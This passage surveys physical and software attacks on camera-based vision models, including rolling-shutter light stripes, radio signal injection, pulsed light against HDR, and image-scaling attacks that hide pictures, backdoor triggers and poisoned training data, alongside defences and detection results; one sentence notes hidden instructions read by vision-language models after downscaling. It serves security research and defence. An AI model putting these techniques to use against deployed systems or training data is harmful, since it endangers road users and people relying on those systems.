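Köhler and colleagues aimed flickering light at the camera itself. They produced stripes on all seven rolling-shutter cameras they tried, including an iPhone 7 and a Google Nest, but not on a camera with a global shutter. To measure the damage, they recorded stripes with a surveillance camera and overlaid them on driving and security videos, which gave about 7 million altered frames. At the most harmful setting, the faster of two object detectors lost up to 90% of the objects it had found in the clean frames, and the slower one up to 65%. (The paper's abstract gives a maximum of 75%.)

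A global shutter removes the stripes, although a bright light can still blind the camera. The extra memory a global shutter needs on the chip makes it more expensive, and replacing the cameras in existing products costs even more. Köhler and colleagues also added a small stripe detector to the first layer of the object-detection network. It was at least 98.8% accurate and added almost no computing time. However, all the stripes came from one camera, and the test didn't include an attacker trying to avoid detection.

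A camera could also randomize its timing. Varying only when each frame starts would probably achieve little, because Sayles and colleagues designed their light to work wherever the stripes fell, and Köhler and colleagues did not target particular rows. Reading the rows in random order should help more, since it would break each stripe into scattered lines. But it would require a different sensor design and would also scatter the outlines of moving objects.

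### Radio interference and false colours

Radio waves can also corrupt a camera's readings on their way to the processor, because cables and metal tracks act as weak antennas in which the waves induce voltages. *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how, in CMOS cameras, altered values appear as noisy dots and the loss of a whole row causes strips of false colour.

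The strips follow from the colour mosaic. Each cell sits under one filter and measures one colour, so two thirds of the colour values in a finished picture are estimates based on neighbouring cells. The processor assigns a colour to each reading purely by its position. In the common Bayer pattern, rows of red and green alternate with rows of green and blue, and a missing row moves everything below it up by one:

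| Row | Colours the processor assumes | Colours it receives after losing row 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | red, green | red, green |
| 2 | green, blue | red, green |
| 3 | red, green | green, blue |
| 4 | green, blue | red, green |

From row 2 down, the processor treats green readings as blue or red, so a lawn turns magenta. It treats red readings as green, so a red lamp comes out a dull green. White surfaces hardly change, because their red, green and blue readings are about equal. If another row goes missing further down, the pattern lines up again and the discoloured strip ends. *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2025) illustrates the danger with a synthetic picture of a traffic light that changes colour.

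CCD sensors, an older type still common in industry and science, allow finer manipulation. *Signal Injection Attacks against CCD Image Sensors* (2021) reports fine-grained changes to their images and shows how these affect automatic barcode scanning.

Radio waves need no line of sight. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which interference cut the performance of vision models by more than half in some cases. Complying with ordinary electromagnetic compatibility standards doesn't solve the problem, because they cover accidental interference. But distance is a serious obstacle. In their own tests, the antenna was 5 to 20 centimetres from a small hobbyist computer with a camera on a cable, which is a much easier target than a camera inside a car.

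Their defence uses cells that many sensors already have, which manufacturers cover completely to measure electronic noise in the dark. Nothing in the scene can change these cells' readings, but interference can, so the system raises an alarm when a reading exceeds a threshold θ. Suppose interference adds δ to the reading, and N(x) is the probability that noise alone stays at or below x. An attack then escapes detection on one row with probability N(θ − δ), and on r independent rows with probability N(θ − δ)ʳ. An attack with a 90% chance of escaping detection on each row would have a 0.5% chance of escaping it on all 50 independent rows.

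The assumption of independence is generous, because the same radio signal hits all the rows. False alarms also accumulate from row to row. At its best, the detector had an equal error rate of 2.7%, so it missed 2.7% of attacks when set to raise false alarms on 2.7% of clean inputs. If that rate applied to single frames, the detector would raise almost one false alarm a second on a camera taking 30 frames a second. A car would need a stricter threshold, or would need to see several consecutive suspicious frames before raising an alarm.

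### The image signal processor

Hardware image processors are proprietary, and *All You Need is RAW* (2021) points out that users do not know how they behave. It also proposes camera processing as a defence against adversarial examples, which is reasonable because noise removal can erase a faint adversarial pattern. But Phan, Mannan and Heide (2021) showed in *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* that a processor can also turn a harmless pattern into an adversarial one.

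Researchers displayed 1,000 photographs on a monitor, captured them with a camera and added faint patterns to the raw sensor data. They designed each pattern to fool a classifier when one image processor handled the data, but not when the others did. With patterns made for the ARM Mali C71, the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label in 93.8% of cases. When the same data went through a different hardware processor, the Movidius Myriad 2, the classifier made a mistake in only 4.8% of cases, and with two simple software processors it made none. Patterns made for the Movidius chip gave similar results. Testing a model with one camera is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform with another.

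Few attackers can alter data between a sensor and its processor, so this experiment is more relevant to testing than to likely attacks. A second experiment was more realistic because the patterns appeared on the monitor and passed through the lens. Every lens blurs fine detail differently, and Phan and colleagues used this to fool the classifier in 90% of cases behind one lens and in less than 10% behind another. The target was still a flat screen directly in front of a fixed camera.

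Many cameras also take several exposures of different lengths in quick succession, which the image processor merges to keep detail in both bright and dark areas. This technique, called high dynamic range (HDR), assumes that the lighting stays the same throughout. Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Attack*, broke that assumption with pulsed light that reached some exposures more than others.

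The lamp added light to the scene, but some cameras recorded a darker picture. Half of the frames from an iPhone 16 Pro became extremely dark, as did about a third of those from a Wyze security camera. Steady light and flashes at random frequencies made the Wyze picture brighter, so glare alone does not explain the darkening. The effect varied across the study's eight camera platforms, and some pictures became overexposed instead.

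Domeke and colleagues propose comparing the exposures before merging them and discarding any that are inconsistent with the rest. Their prototype found the corrupted exposure in all 756 test cases and rejected no clean ones. It cut the median error in brightness from 60% to 13%. They tested it on night scenes in their own software because outsiders can't access the processing in commercial cameras. Only manufacturers could add the check to those cameras. Discarding an exposure also loses some detail.

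### From the laboratory to the road

Later tests on moving vehicles support the laboratory results for cameras and recognition models, but these studies do not show a production car making a dangerous manoeuvre.

In 2021, Köhler and colleagues could show the effect of stripes on a complete driving system only in a simulator. When a pedestrian crossed the road, the simulated car's collision rate rose from 5% to 47% with one object detector and to 67% with the other. When a cyclist crossed, it rose from 0% to 97% with the first detector and from 15% to 65% with the second. *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) tested rolling-shutter stripes on a physical testbed, where a sign-recognition model was wrong in up to 94% of frames as a vehicle passed.

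The infrared attacks also worked on moving cameras. Zimmer and colleagues drove past signs at 10 and 30 km/h, and their patterns worked in 80% to 99% of frames, depending on the goal. Kühr and colleagues drove through an indoor car park at no more than 10 km/h, and the share of misread frames ranged from 23% to 98% across seven models and five drives. Both teams mounted their own unfiltered cameras in the car and ran openly available models on the recordings, so they didn't test whether a misread sign would make a car brake or accelerate. Kühr and colleagues say they left this out because planning and control differ so much between vehicles.

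Domeke and colleagues ran the test closest to a real product. They tested a comma 3X, a driver-assistance device that runs the open-source software OpenPilot, outdoors in a stationary setup. The area around a traffic cone became severely dark in 23% of frames. The display also showed neither the planned path nor the warning that the path was blocked, though both had appeared in the control tests. The team does not claim to know which part of the software failed.

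### Agreement between frames and between sensors

A driving system can track a sign over many frames and discount a reading that keeps changing. This works against errors that flicker but not against steady ones. In one of Zimmer and colleagues' drives, the classifier gave the same wrong answer in 162 of 163 frames. Köhler and colleagues measured how much each frame differed from the one before. With a threshold that allowed no false alarms, this method caught every blinding attack but only 6.55% of the striped frames in the hardest case. Waiting for more frames can also delay braking.

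Adding sensors is the other obvious check. Köhler and colleagues are sceptical, because extra cameras raise costs and the system still has to work out which sensor is wrong. Their simulated car also had a second camera, satellite positioning and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, but it still hit pedestrians. It used the lidar only to locate itself and the second camera only for traffic lights, so neither could correct the camera under attack.

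Redundant sensors should also have different weaknesses. Two cameras without infrared filters will both record an infrared pattern, and radio interference can disrupt several devices at once. Phan and colleagues' results suggest that cameras with different image processors would often disagree about a hostile pattern. But when the team made patterns for one hardware processor without trying to spare the other, 28% to 34% of them also caused mistakes when the other processor was used. An attacker could presumably raise that share by designing patterns for both.

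A car can check speed limits against a map, which does not depend on the camera. Zimmer and colleagues point out that maps are often missing or out of date for new roads, indoor sites and construction zones. They expect that even a car with an accurate map would brake if it read a sign as 20 km/h where the map lists 80.

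## How downscaling can change what an image shows

Software usually shrinks, or downscales, a camera image or an uploaded picture before the model runs. Some common downscaling methods ignore most of the original pixels. An attacker who sets the few pixels these methods use can make the small picture show something quite different from the large one.

### Why images have to shrink

Most image classifiers accept only one size of input. *Seeing is Not Believing* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2019) checked nine well-known models and found that all of them had a fixed input size. For LeNet-5, an early model for recognizing handwritten digits, it was just 32 by 32 pixels. (This is a different team from the Xiao and colleagues who surveyed sensor security.) *Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2017) points out that building a network for the largest image anyone might send would make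 both training and classification inefficient.

Developers who choose their own camera may still have to downscale its images. The chip maker NVIDIA offered sample self-driving models that took images of 200 by 66 pixels, but none of the cameras it recommended produced images of that size. Their resolutions ranged from 320 by 240 to 1928 by 1208.

*Steal the Patch Size* (2026) distinguishes between models for images and text that resize every image to one fixed square and those that adapt the resolution to the input. The effect described below mainly concerns fixed-size models, and adaptive models when they have to shrink an image a lot.

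Developers may not know which resizing method they use. Xiao and colleagues examined sample programs for three popular machine-learning frameworks, and all of the programs resized images implicitly, using the framework's default method.

### How a program computes one output pixel

To shrink a row of n pixels to n′ pixels, a program takes a weighted average of the pixels near each of n′ evenly spaced positions along the original row. The distance between neighbouring positions is the scaling ratio, β = n/n′. The pattern of weights is called a kernel, and its width, σ, is the number of source pixels it spans. Common libraries resize an image horizontally and then vertically, so the same description applies to columns.

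The methods differ in their kernels. Nearest-neighbour scaling copies only the closest pixel, so σ = 1. Bilinear scaling reduces a pixel's weight linearly with its distance from the centre, and its simplest version spans two pixels in each direction. Bicubic scaling uses a cubic curve instead, and its simplest version spans four. Area scaling takes the unweighted average of all the pixels in a block, so σ = β.

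Here is a row of 12 grey pixels, where 0 is black and 255 is white:

200, 200, 20, 200 | 200, 200, 200, 200 | 200, 200, 20, 200

Shrinking the 12 pixels to three gives β = 4, with one output pixel for each block of four. Suppose each sampling position falls in the middle of a block, between the second and third pixels, and nearest-neighbour scaling breaks the tie by taking the third. The bicubic weights below come from one common choice of curve.

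| Method | Weights within each block | Output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nearest-neighbour | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 20, 200, 20 |
| Bilinear, σ = 2 | 0, 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 110, 200, 110 |
| Bicubic, σ = 4 | −1/16, 9/16, 9/16, −1/16 | 99, 200, 99 |
| Area, σ = 4 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 155, 200, 155 |

A person would call the original row light grey with two dark specks. Nearest-neighbour scaling makes two thirds of it almost black, while area scaling keeps all of it fairly light. If each dark pixel moved one place to the right, the original would look much the same, but nearest-neighbour scaling would skip the dark pixels and produce 200, 200, 200.

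The bicubic result is darker than the bilinear one, even though the bicubic kernel uses all four pixels. The two outer pixels have too little weight to offset a dark pixel near the centre. So using every pixel doesn't guarantee a representative output, because the output also depends on the weights.

This does little harm to ordinary photographs because their neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so one pixel can represent its block.

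### What share of the pixels counts

Quiring and colleagues, whose 2020 paper traced the weakness to its cause, give an upper limit on r, the share of source pixels that a downscaling method considers:

r ≤ σₕσᵥ / (βₕβᵥ)

The subscripts h and v stand for the horizontal and vertical directions. The formula holds because each output pixel draws on at most σₕσᵥ source pixels, and there is one output pixel for every βₕβᵥ source pixels.

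Shrinking an image from 896 by 896 pixels to 224 by 224 gives β = 4 in both directions. With nearest-neighbour scaling, r is at most (1 · 1)/(4 · 4) = 1/16. The other 15/16 of the image, about 750,000 pixels, could have any values without changing the model's input. With a bilinear kernel of fixed width 2, r is at most (2 · 2)/(4 · 4) = 1/4.

Doubling the image's width and height cuts these shares to a quarter, so an attacker can lower r by sending a larger image.

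The actual share can be below the limit. In an example from Quiring and colleagues, a bilinear kernel shrinks nine pixels to two but uses only three of the nine, because one sampling position falls exactly on a pixel and that pixel's neighbours get zero weight. The limit can also exceed 1, in which case the kernel's successive positions overlap and the program reads some pixels more than once.

The weakness therefore arises when the step between sampling positions is long and the kernel is too narrow to cover the gap. Quiring and colleagues call the result targeted aliasing, since the attacker places detail where sparse sampling will pick it up.

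### Wolves hidden in pictures of sheep

Xiao and colleagues published the first examples in a 2017 preprint. One image showed sheep at full size, but a standard classifier labelled it "white wolf" because the downscaled copy showed a wolf. In other examples, downscaling turned one handwritten digit into another. They illustrated the cause with a 4-by-4 image that nearest-neighbour scaling reduces to 2 by 2, ignoring three quarters of the pixels. They also suggested bicubic scaling as a less vulnerable alternative.

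In their 2019 paper, Xiao and colleagues automated the creation of images that show something different when downscaled. They tested the resizing functions used with Caffe, TensorFlow and Torch, three frameworks for building neural networks, and found nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic scaling all vulnerable. They had not verified the attack on area scaling or on Lanczos scaling, which uses a more elaborate kernel, and warned against treating a failed attempt as evidence of safety.

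They then tested commercial image-recognition services from Microsoft Azure, Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent. These services don't publish their resizing method or input size, but the team inferred suitable ones from the services' outputs. They collected 935 images in 17 categories, none of them sheep or similar animals, and hid the same picture of a sheep in each. Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent ranked "sheep" or "goat" as the most likely label for every image. Azure's results were harder to score because the service returns several tags and a description, but it tagged more than 60% of the images as sheep with a confidence above 0.9.

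This is strong evidence that the services resized images unsafely at the time, but weaker evidence that the attack would also have fooled people, because the 935-image test recorded only the services' answers. The images measured 800 by 600 pixels, so for a model with a 224-pixel input, β would have been only about 2.7 along the shorter side. Hiding a picture at such a low ratio is difficult, as the next experiment shows. Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent confirmed the problem and said they were fixing it, and Microsoft acknowledged it and discussed possible solutions with the team.

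The four services presumably ran different models. The team knew none of them and didn't need to, because a model computes the same answer for the downscaled image as for the hidden picture, as with any collision. A more accurate model only recognizes that picture more reliably.

The effect does not require an AI model. Xiao and colleagues also found it in mainstream web browsers, which scale images when someone zooms a page, so two people with different screens might see different content in the same file. The hidden picture can also contain text. *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) studies instructions that vision-language models can read only after heavy downscaling.

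Cropping, blurring or rotating an image before the program resizes it can interfere with the effect by disturbing the arrangement of pixels on which it depends. According to Xiao and colleagues, an attacker who knows the exact steps may be able to allow for them. As a possible defence, they suggest removing randomly chosen rows or columns of pixels before scaling, because an attacker can't predict which ones will be removed.

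### What people noticed

An image of this kind must look like the innocent source picture S at full size and match the hidden picture T when downscaled. The difficulty is in doing both, since an attacker could easily match T alone by sending an enlarged copy of it.

This is because the limit on r forces the pixels with large weights to carry T, while the others can still show S. If the pixels with large weights are sparse, a person sees S with faint noise, but if they are dense, T shows through. The choice of pictures also matters. Xiao and colleagues note that a black picture hidden in a white one would leave visible dark dots even if the rest of the attack worked.

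Quiring and colleagues measured the two aims separately. They took 600 source images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and paired each with a random target image from a different class. The images fell into five ranges of scaling ratio, with 120 in each: 2 to 3, 3 to 4, 4 to 5, 5 to 7.5 and 7.5 to 10. They tested resizing functions from the OpenCV, TensorFlow and Pillow libraries.

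To test the first aim, the researchers gave the downscaled images to VGG19 and counted an attack as successful if the classifier's five most likely labels included at least one of its top five for the target image. This test is generous, but the attack clearly worked with nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic scaling in all three libraries. The success rate was notably lower only for Pillow's bilinear scaling, at 87%, because some pairs of images had no solution.

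For the second aim, 36 people judged full-size manipulated images, three from each band. They could choose one or more of three classes: the source, the hidden target and something unrelated. An attack counted as successful only if the person chose the source and nothing else.

With OpenCV and TensorFlow, participants missed most manipulated images once the scaling ratio exceeded 5. With Pillow's bilinear and bicubic scaling, the attacks fooled the classifier, but participants noticed the hidden picture every time.

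A numerical measure showed the same trend. At high ratios with OpenCV and TensorFlow, the peak signal-to-noise ratio between the source and the manipulated image rose above 25 decibels. For pixel values from 0 to 255, this corresponds to a typical change of less than about 14 grey levels. (Typical here means the root-mean-square difference, which gives large changes extra influence.)

The study probably overstates how often people would notice in practice. The participants knew they had to look for classes, and the hidden class was on the list in front of them. Someone scrolling through thousands of images has neither advantage. On the other hand, the attackers used the standard method for every library without tailoring it to Pillow.

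### The same name for different kernels

The difference between the libraries comes down to kernel width. Quiring and colleagues read the source code of OpenCV 4.1, TensorFlow 1.14 and Pillow 6.0 and found these values of σ:

| Method | OpenCV | TensorFlow | Pillow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nearest-neighbour | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bilinear | 2 | 2 | 2β |
| Bicubic | 4 | 4 | 4β |
| Lanczos | 8 | not offered | 6β |
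| Area | β | β | β |

At a downscaling ratio of β = 5, OpenCV's bilinear scaling reads at most 4 of every 25 source pixels (16%). Pillow's kernel widens with the ratio, to 10 pixels in this case, so it covers every source pixel, and successive positions overlap by half. Each source pixel therefore typically affects four output pixels, two in each direction. Changing a source pixel to correct one output pixel also alters the others, so the attacker has to make larger changes in more places, until the hidden picture becomes visible in the source image.

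OpenCV's bicubic kernel is another example of why the limit on r is only a rough guide. At β = 5, it can read up to 16/25, or 64%, of the pixels, but most of the weight is on the few nearest the centre, as in the grey row above. The participants still missed most of the manipulated images when β was above 5.

Pillow was not safe in its nearest-neighbour mode, which, like that of other libraries, reads only one source pixel for each output pixel. In the version tested, this mode was the default when programmers used Pillow directly.

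Pillow adopted wide kernels to improve the look of downscaled images, not to stop attacks. Lundh (2005), in *downscaling by area averaging*, a message to the mailing list of Pillow's predecessor PIL, called PIL's fixed-size bilinear and bicubic kernels "not very good" for downsampling. According to Pillow's release notes, the two methods used a fixed number of source pixels, 2 by 2 and 4 by 4, with unsatisfactory results, until version 2.7.0 (2014) made the kernel size flexible. The change also removed much of a vulnerability that was first published three years later.

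Narrow kernels stayed in use elsewhere partly because they are fast. The comparison table in Pillow's *Concepts* gives nearest-neighbour scaling the top rating for speed but no stars for quality, and Lanczos scaling the top rating for quality but the lowest for speed.

The libraries have changed since these tests, so the kernel table is not a guide to current software:

- Pillow's release notes for version 7.0.0 (2020) record that the default for resizing changed from nearest-neighbour to bicubic. Nearest-neighbour scaling remains in use for black-and-white images with one bit per pixel and for images that store colours as entries in a palette.
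- TensorFlow now offers an anti-aliasing option, which widens the kernel during downscaling, but its documentation lists the option as off by default. Posit's *op image resize*, a documentation page for the Keras library, shows the same default.
- PyTorch's *Resize* page states that anti-aliasing has been on by default for bilinear and bicubic scaling since version 0.17 of its image library, torchvision.

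PyTorch developers could easily overlook a difference in how their images were downscaled. A program can hold a picture either as a Pillow image or as a tensor, which is an array of numbers. Resizing a Pillow image in bilinear or bicubic mode always applied anti-aliasing, but resizing a tensor did so only if the programmer asked for it. An older version of the PyTorch page warned that this could lead to "significant differences in the performance of a network" and advised developers to train and run a model with the same type of input.

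To tell whether a system that uses "bilinear scaling" is vulnerable, one therefore also needs to know the library, its version, the anti-aliasing setting and sometimes the format in which the program holds the image.

### Hidden changes to training data

The attacks described so far target a finished model. Downscaling can also hide changes to the data a model learns from, which security researchers call data poisoning. Human inspection, which is usually expected to catch such changes, fails if people look at the full-size images and the model trains on smaller copies.

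Quiring and Rieck (2020) tested two kinds of poisoning in *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks*. The first was a backdoor, which makes a model give the answer the attacker wants when an image contains a chosen pattern, the trigger, and behave normally otherwise. The second was clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker blends a faint copy of one particular picture, say of a dog, into training pictures of cats. The cat pictures keep their correct label, but the model learns to classify that dog picture as a cat.

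They used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny images in ten classes, and a simple network that takes 32 by 32 pixel images. They enlarged the images to 256 by 256 so that they could then shrink them, at a scaling ratio of 8. The trigger was a black square in a corner.

When 5% of the training images contained the trigger, the backdoor worked almost perfectly, and accuracy on normal images hardly changed. Hiding the square through downscaling didn't change the success rate, whether the team hid it in the training images or only in the images it later showed to the finished model. The hidden square still left some unusual noise in its corner of the image, but Quiring and Rieck expected a quick check to miss it.

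Clean-label poisoning was easier to hide than a black square, which has hard edges, because a faint change spread over the whole image turns into faint noise. Across 50 randomly chosen pairs of classes, downscaling reduced the poisoning's success only slightly. Quiring and Rieck could not see the added picture even when they looked closely, but they did not test this with independent judges.

The backdoor had another weakness that downscaling did not remove. Poisoned images carried the attacker's label, so a picture of a ship might be filed under "horse", and a reviewer could notice the mistake without seeing the square. *Decamouflage* (2020) gives a face-recognition example without this weakness. At full size, the poisoned file shows the system's administrator and has their name as its label. The picture with the trigger appears only in the downscaled copy, so a person who checks faces against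 names finds nothing wrong.

The attacker has to get files into the training set and know how the developer will resize them, which takes more access than sending one image to a finished model. Quiring and Rieck consider this plausible for an insider, or for an outside company that trains the model. The experiments used a small network and enlarged thumbnails, so the 5% figure may not carry over to large models and real photographs. Quiring and Rieck describe their trigger as simple and not optimized, and it needed a relatively large number of poisoned images. In 2019, Xiao and colleagues had no evidence that anyone had poisoned a public data set in this way.

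Xiao and colleagues proposed two automatic checks that compare the full-size image with its downscaled copy. The first compares how many pixels have each brightness, and the second compares how far pixels of each brightness lie from the centre of the image. In the test by Quiring and Rieck, neither reliably detected the backdoor, because a small square barely changes these statistics for a whole image. On clean-label poisoning, with false alarms on 1% of clean images, the first check caught 94.5% of manipulated images and the second caught 48.2%. An attacker who knew about the checks could lower these detection rates considerably.

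A safer resizing method would keep the hidden content from reaching the model, but as Quiring and Rieck point out, it would not reveal that someone had tampered with the data. Reviewers can check for tampering by viewing the images at the size the model receives, where the black square is visible.

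## What anti-aliasing prevents and what it leaves open

If a downscaling method uses only a few source pixels, whoever sets those pixels controls the downscaled image. As a remedy, Quiring and colleagues describe an ideal robust scaler that reads every source pixel at least once and gives every pixel in its kernel the same weight. Reading every pixel requires a kernel at least as wide as the scaling ratio (σ ≥ β).

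An anti-aliasing scaler works very well against hidden pictures. It does not protect against ordinary adversarial examples, and it can erase fine detail that a person sees clearly in the original.

### Why an average is hard to manipulate

Area scaling comes closest to the ideal, because it replaces each block of pixels with its average. Suppose a 4-by-4 block is light grey (200) and an attacker wants it to come out nearly black (20). Changing one of the 16 pixels is enough with nearest-neighbour scaling, but with area scaling the average has to fall by 180. The attacker can darken every pixel by 180 or turn about nine tenths of them black, and either way the block looks dark at full size. The share of pixels that must turn black is the same for a block of any size, so sending a larger image no longer helps the attacker.

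Quiring and colleagues tested this with two attacks designed for area scaling. Both made the classifier recognize the hidden picture every time, but they largely overwrote the innocent one. The typical change per pixel was about 95 grey levels for one attack and 118 for the other, compared with less than 14 in the best-hidden attacks on weaker methods. The attack that altered as few pixels as possible usually had to change about half of them, and 28% in the most favourable cases. Even when the researchers gave the attacker the best-matching innocent picture for each target, the typical changes were about 40 and 64 grey levels. In this experiment the researchers judged visibility themselves instead of using a panel of volunteers, but changes this large are almost certainly visible.

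Pillow's wide bilinear and bicubic kernels also read every pixel but give more weight to those near the centre. Volunteers had noticed every standard attack on them, but those attacks were not tailored to Pillow, so Quiring and colleagues tried one that was, on 120 pairs of images for each method. It never fooled the classifier with bilinear scaling. It fooled it once with bicubic scaling, but that image had obvious traces of the hidden picture. This result rules out one strategy, whereas the argument about averages applies to any attack on area scaling.

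Robust scaling reads every pixel, and the time this takes could matter in a real-time system. Giving the pixels equal weights also blurs the picture and may remove structure that a model needs to recognize an object. Quiring and colleagues recommend area scaling where this blur does not harm later steps.

A robust scaler also weakens an attacker's changes without removing them. The remaining traces were too weak to produce the attacker's chosen label, but they sometimes stopped the classifier from recognizing the original picture. An attacker who will accept any wrong label may therefore still succeed.

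### Repairing the pixels that the scaler will read

A developer who has to keep a vulnerable scaler can clean the image before scaling it. Quiring and colleagues' selective median filter identifies the pixels that the scaler will read and replaces each one with the median of the surrounding pixels that the scaler will not read. The window around each pixel is twice the scaling ratio in each dimension, so neighbouring windows overlap.

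The row of 12 grey pixels from the previous section shows the difference. It was light grey (200) with two dark specks (20), placed where nearest-neighbour scaling would read them:

| Method | Output |
| --- | --- |
| Nearest-neighbour | 20, 200, 20 |
| Area | 155, 200, 155 |
| Median filter, then nearest-neighbour | 200, 200, 200 |

Area scaling leaves a grey trace of each speck, while the median filter removes both specks completely because a few extreme values can't move a median far. To move it far, an attacker has to change about half the pixels in the window.

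With the filter in place, none of the standard attacks produced the attacker's label, and the classifier gave at least 99.6% of the attacked images the same label as their untouched originals. The filter left the label unchanged on 98.9% to 99.6% of clean images, depending on the scaling method and library.

Attackers who knew about the filter did little better. They could fool the classifier only when allowed to change about 40% of the pixels in each window, and even changing 20% left clear traces. Volunteers spotted the hidden picture in the vast majority of these images. The few others were so distorted that the volunteers had trouble recognizing anything else in them.

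The median filter's running time grows with the square of the scaling ratio. For applications that need more speed, Quiring and colleagues propose picking a random pixel from each window instead of the median. This random filter also blocked every standard attack, but it is noisier. Depending on the method and library, it changed the classifier's prediction on 2% to 11% of clean images. In their timing test, area scaling and both filters took much longer than nearest-neighbour scaling, but the filters were almost ten times faster than running VGG19.

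### Detecting tampered images

Robust scaling leaves a system's owner unaware of attempted attacks. Detection can identify an attacker, clean up training images, or protect a product whose resizing code the owner can't change.

*Decamouflage* checks for tampered images with three tests, combined by majority vote. The first shrinks the image, enlarges it and compares the result with the original, since a tampered image comes back as a different picture. The second replaces each pixel with the darkest one nearby, which tends to bring out hidden content. The third converts the image into frequencies, where regularly spaced changes appear as extra bright points.

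The researchers chose the alarm thresholds on one collection of photographs and tested them on another. The combined detector was 99.9% accurate when they set the thresholds with examples of the attack, and 99.8% when they used only clean images. It took less than 174 milliseconds per image on an ordinary PC.

In 2023, Quiring, Müller and Rieck retested the individual methods on a wider range of libraries and scaling algorithms. Counting bright points was no better than guessing, because ordinary photographs can also have several. For example, the regular bars of a car's radiator grille produce the same kind of pattern. Shrinking and enlarging was 98.5% accurate when they compared the two images pixel by pixel.

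Their own methods rely on the defender knowing which pixels the scaler reads, and so being able to calculate where the bright points of an attack must appear. Two variants that search only there reached accuracies of 99.9% and 100%. Comparing each image with a copy cleaned by the median filter gave 99.8%.

These figures are for attacks that replace the whole picture. Small hidden regions, such as the trigger for a backdoor, are much harder to detect. The main experiment used a black square that covered 225 pixels, less than half a percent of the downscaled image. Every method in *Decamouflage* did about as well as guessing. Of the new methods, the best frequency test was 90% accurate, and two tests that compared the image patch by patch were about 76% accurate.

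The patch-based tests must have caught only about 54% of the attacks, not at least three out of four as the paper says. Their 76% score is accuracy over equal numbers of clean and tampered images, so guessing would score 50%. The 54% follows from that accuracy and the false-alarm rates of 1% to 2%, and the same calculation gives about 81% for the frequency test. A combination of the best test of each type caught 86% of the attacks, with false alarms on 2% of clean images.

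Even a low false-alarm rate can burden a busy service. If one upload in 10,000 is an attack, a 1% rate produces about 100 false alarms for every attack.

The frequency tests were also unreliable against attackers who knew about them. Quiring, Müller and Rieck expect the pixel comparisons to withstand such attackers when the whole picture changes, but they left open whether this holds when only a small region changes. They recommend using frequency tests and pixel comparisons together, alongside robust scaling.

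### When the attacker also uses the model's weaknesses

All these defences rest on the assumption that the attacker wants to replace one picture with another. An adversarial example exploits a weakness in the model, so it needs only a slight change to the picture. The scaler still matters, because it affects how easy that change is to hide.

An attacker who can see only a system's final answers has to find such a change by trial and error. In *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022) found that a single preprocessing step made leading attacks of this kind up to seven times less effective. They attribute this to invariance. Most preprocessing makes a system insensitive to certain changes in the input, so an attack that ignores the preprocessing tries many changes that never reach the model.

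That drop depends on the attacker's ignorance of the preprocessing. Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2022), in *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, made the attack take the scaler into account and found that a vulnerable scaler then helps the attacker. They used photographs three times as wide and high as the model's input and counted how often they could cause a wrong answer with a change below a fixed size. For one of the two attacks they adapted, the success rates were:

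| What the attack faced | After 10,000 queries | After 20,000 queries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model alone, without a scaler | 33% | 53% |
| Model behind a vulnerable bilinear scaler | 74% | 90% |
| The same scaler with the median filter | 39% | 67% |
| The same, with an attack not adapted to the filter | 19% | 34% |

The adapted attack shows that, even with the median filter, the scaler made the system easier to attack. The test in the last row, run by itself, would have wrongly suggested that the filter made the system safer than the model alone.

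The median filter failed because adversarial examples need only small changes, while Quiring and colleagues had measured it against attackers who needed large ones. Take seven pixels with values from 97 to 103. To move their median from 100 to 200, an attacker has to raise four of them by about 100 levels each, but raising the middle pixel by one level is enough to move the median to 101. The three detectors from *Decamouflage* also failed because they could not distinguish changes this small from the normal variation between photographs.

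The median filter is a partial defence that becomes less effective as the attacker makes more queries, although Gao and colleagues count it among the four defences, out of five tested, that they conclude were ineffective. After 10,000 queries, the vulnerable scaler had raised the attacker's success rate by 41 percentage points, and the filter removed about 35 points of that increase. After 20,000 queries, the increase was 37 points, and the filter removed 23.

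Gao and colleagues refute the idea that a defence which blocks hidden pictures also closes the weakness in the scaler. Quiring and colleagues wrote that their defence "protects from all possible attack variants", but this is wrong for the median filter. Their narrower finding that the filter blocks hidden pictures still stands, because nobody in this exchange has shown that it lets a completely different picture through unnoticed.

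The evidence also still supports robust scaling. Gao and colleagues tested area scaling and Pillow's bilinear scaling against an attacker with full knowledge of the model, and neither gave the attacker an extra advantage. The random filter didn't either. It is equally likely to pick any pixel in a window, so on average it makes any scaler behave something like area scaling. In all three cases, the model remains as vulnerable to ordinary adversarial examples as it was before.

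Gao and colleagues therefore advise developers to choose a scaler that is robust by design instead of adding a filter or detector to a weak one. They acknowledge that this can require changing software libraries or even retraining the model, and can reduce performance. Quiring, Müller and Rieck left the combined attack out of their study because it depends on the particular model, so their near-perfect detection rates do not apply to that attack.

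Tencent's commercial image-analysis service also had this weakness. On 100 photographs, the attack that took scaling into account succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 22% for the one that did not. Tencent had said in 2019 that it was fixing its image scaling, so this result suggests the fix was late or incomplete.

### Visible detail that disappears

Hidden pictures are content that appears only after downscaling. Downscaling can also make content that a person can see at full size disappear from the model's input, and robust scaling does not prevent this.

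Two neighbouring pixels with values of 10 and 30 average 20, as do two pixels that are both 20, so after downscaling nobody can tell which pair was in the original. A large area of alternating 10s and 30s has a fine texture at full size, but area scaling turns it into the same flat grey as an area of plain 20s.

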